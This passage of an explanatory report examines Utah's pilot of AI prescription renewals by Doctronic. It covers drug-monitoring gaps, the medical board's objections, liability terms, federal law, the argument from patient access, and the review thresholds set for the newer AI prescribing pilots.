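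| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No AI renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test of salts and kidney function on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

The two statements could be consistent if the office meant only drugs such as warfarin and lithium, which are not on the list and whose doses depend on frequent blood tests. But "routine monitoring" normally also covers the yearly kidney and potassium tests for ramipril. Nonalgorithmic names two more listed drugs that need blood tests for safe use, the thyroid hormone levothyroxine and the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan. The memorandum itself mentions that kidney function matters for metformin, which is also on the list.

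So part of the argument for making records optional depends on an exclusion that the state hasn't fully carried out. The proposed safeguards would fix part of this, but they don't cover ramipril or spironolactone. Both drugs raise potassium, and some patients take them together. The safeguard for chlorthalidone could easily extend to both.

There is little public sign that the state adopted the proposals. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list but doesn't name them, so flecainide may or may not be one.

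### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They objected that nobody had consulted them and that overseeing refills was a job for licensed practitioners. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that members also questioned particular drugs on the list and asked who would be liable for mistakes. The board's chair, the family doctor Alan Smith, had told a meeting in March, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths." Several members said that refilling prescriptions without seeing the patient was essentially practising medicine without a licence.

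The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). It wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the company had adopted many of their suggestions, but it didn't report whether those reviewers had thought the pilot safe. It also argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviews every refill in phase one.

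That answer is reasonable for phase one if the physicians catch enough of the errors. But it gives no reason to think that phase two, which the board had most cause to worry about, will be safe. The state could have promised not to start phase two until the board had seen the results.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

When a doctor renews the wrong medicine, the patient can complain to the doctor, the licensing board or the doctor's insurer. Jaiswal and colleagues list five parties involved in an AI renewal: the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state agency, the pharmacy, and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

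The AI office found in its memorandum that those terms denied any doctor–patient relationship, stated that the company couldn't be liable for malpractice, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would be $200 for nearly everyone. The office proposed to delete the malpractice clause and to lift the other two restrictions for AI renewals. At the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues were still criticising the denial of a relationship and the limit on damages, along with a clause that sends disputes to individual arbitration.

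The agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI. How courts would treat a claim is unknown. Michelle Mello, who studies health law at Stanford, says in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that nobody has yet asked a court to decide the question.

Patients may also find it hard to get evidence. The agreement exempts Doctronic from a state rule requiring telehealth providers to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available. The company must still log every decision its AI makes, so an investigator should be able to reconstruct what happened.

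Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal law, which still applies under the agreement. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically lets an AI program handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had sought the agency's permission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). While a physician reviews every renewal, the company can argue that its AI only supports a professional's decision, but that argument would be much weaker in phase two. If the FDA then changed its position, it could end the pilot, whatever its results.

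### The case for access

In MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency doctor describes a woman in her 60s who came to hospital at 11 p.m. because she had run out of blood-pressure tablets days earlier. Her own doctor had no appointments for weeks, and nobody would approve a refill by phone. She waited four hours and paid far more than an office visit would have cost to get a drug she had taken successfully for five years.

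Many people in Utah could be in her position. Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) presents the pilot as affordable care that the medical profession is resisting. The AI office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. That estimate covers every reason for missing doses, but faster renewals help only people who stopped because they couldn't get a prescription.

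The emergency doctor nevertheless opposes the pilot, because she thinks it gives up on the relationship between doctor and patient. Mello raises a more specific objection in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Patients who skip a renewal visit also miss a chance for preventive care. That objection doesn't apply to the woman in the hospital, who had no visit to skip.

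For her, even an imperfect renewal would probably have been better than several days without tablets. In Utah, a pharmacist's emergency refill might have solved the immediate problem with less risk, since it lasts about a month and leaves the longer-term decision to a doctor. The AI would help people with no doctor to go back to the most, but it is also least likely to find their records. The benefit so far is small, with fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months.

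### New pilots and outside evaluators

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems, and the other two concern prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI's service, which will renew long-term medicines for adults whose condition is stable and screen for suicidal thoughts. Nolla Health's AI goes beyond renewal by examining photographs of the patient's face and choosing an acne treatment that no doctor has prescribed for them before.

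| Pilot | Review before release | Review after release | Condition for less review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, 192 drugs | 250 patients | 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | Measures without pass marks |
| Legion, some psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | 1,000 requests, then a monthly sample | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla, eight acne creams and gels | 100 patients | 400 patients, checked weekly, then at least 10% a month | No pass mark reported |
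| August AI, long-term medicines | All cases at first | In later phases | Written approval from regulators |

Even if physicians found no errors among Nolla's 100 patients, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3%. That is easier to accept for a cream that may cause redness and peeling than for ramipril. Nolla's first phase also covers only eight treatments, which gives about 12 patients per treatment, compared with Doctronic's 1.3. Weekly review of the later cases gives physicians a chance to stop a treatment that is irritating someone's skin.

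The state seems to have learned from the dispute with the medical board. Nolla met with the board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Mello had warned of scope creep, in which a state accepts one use of AI and soon has many more. Within ten months of Doctronic's launch, Utah had gone from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it write new ones, though for a narrow and fairly safe group of drugs.

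Utah also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which will test AI tools and report what they find. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), third-party evaluators will help oversee the expanded programme, and the planned tools include an improved refill system. Both health systems hold their patients' test results and notes, so an AI that renews prescriptions there could check a potassium result before deciding, and an evaluator could compare its renewals with the full record. Neither is possible while the AI and the physician who checks it rely on a list of dispensed medicines and the patient's answers.
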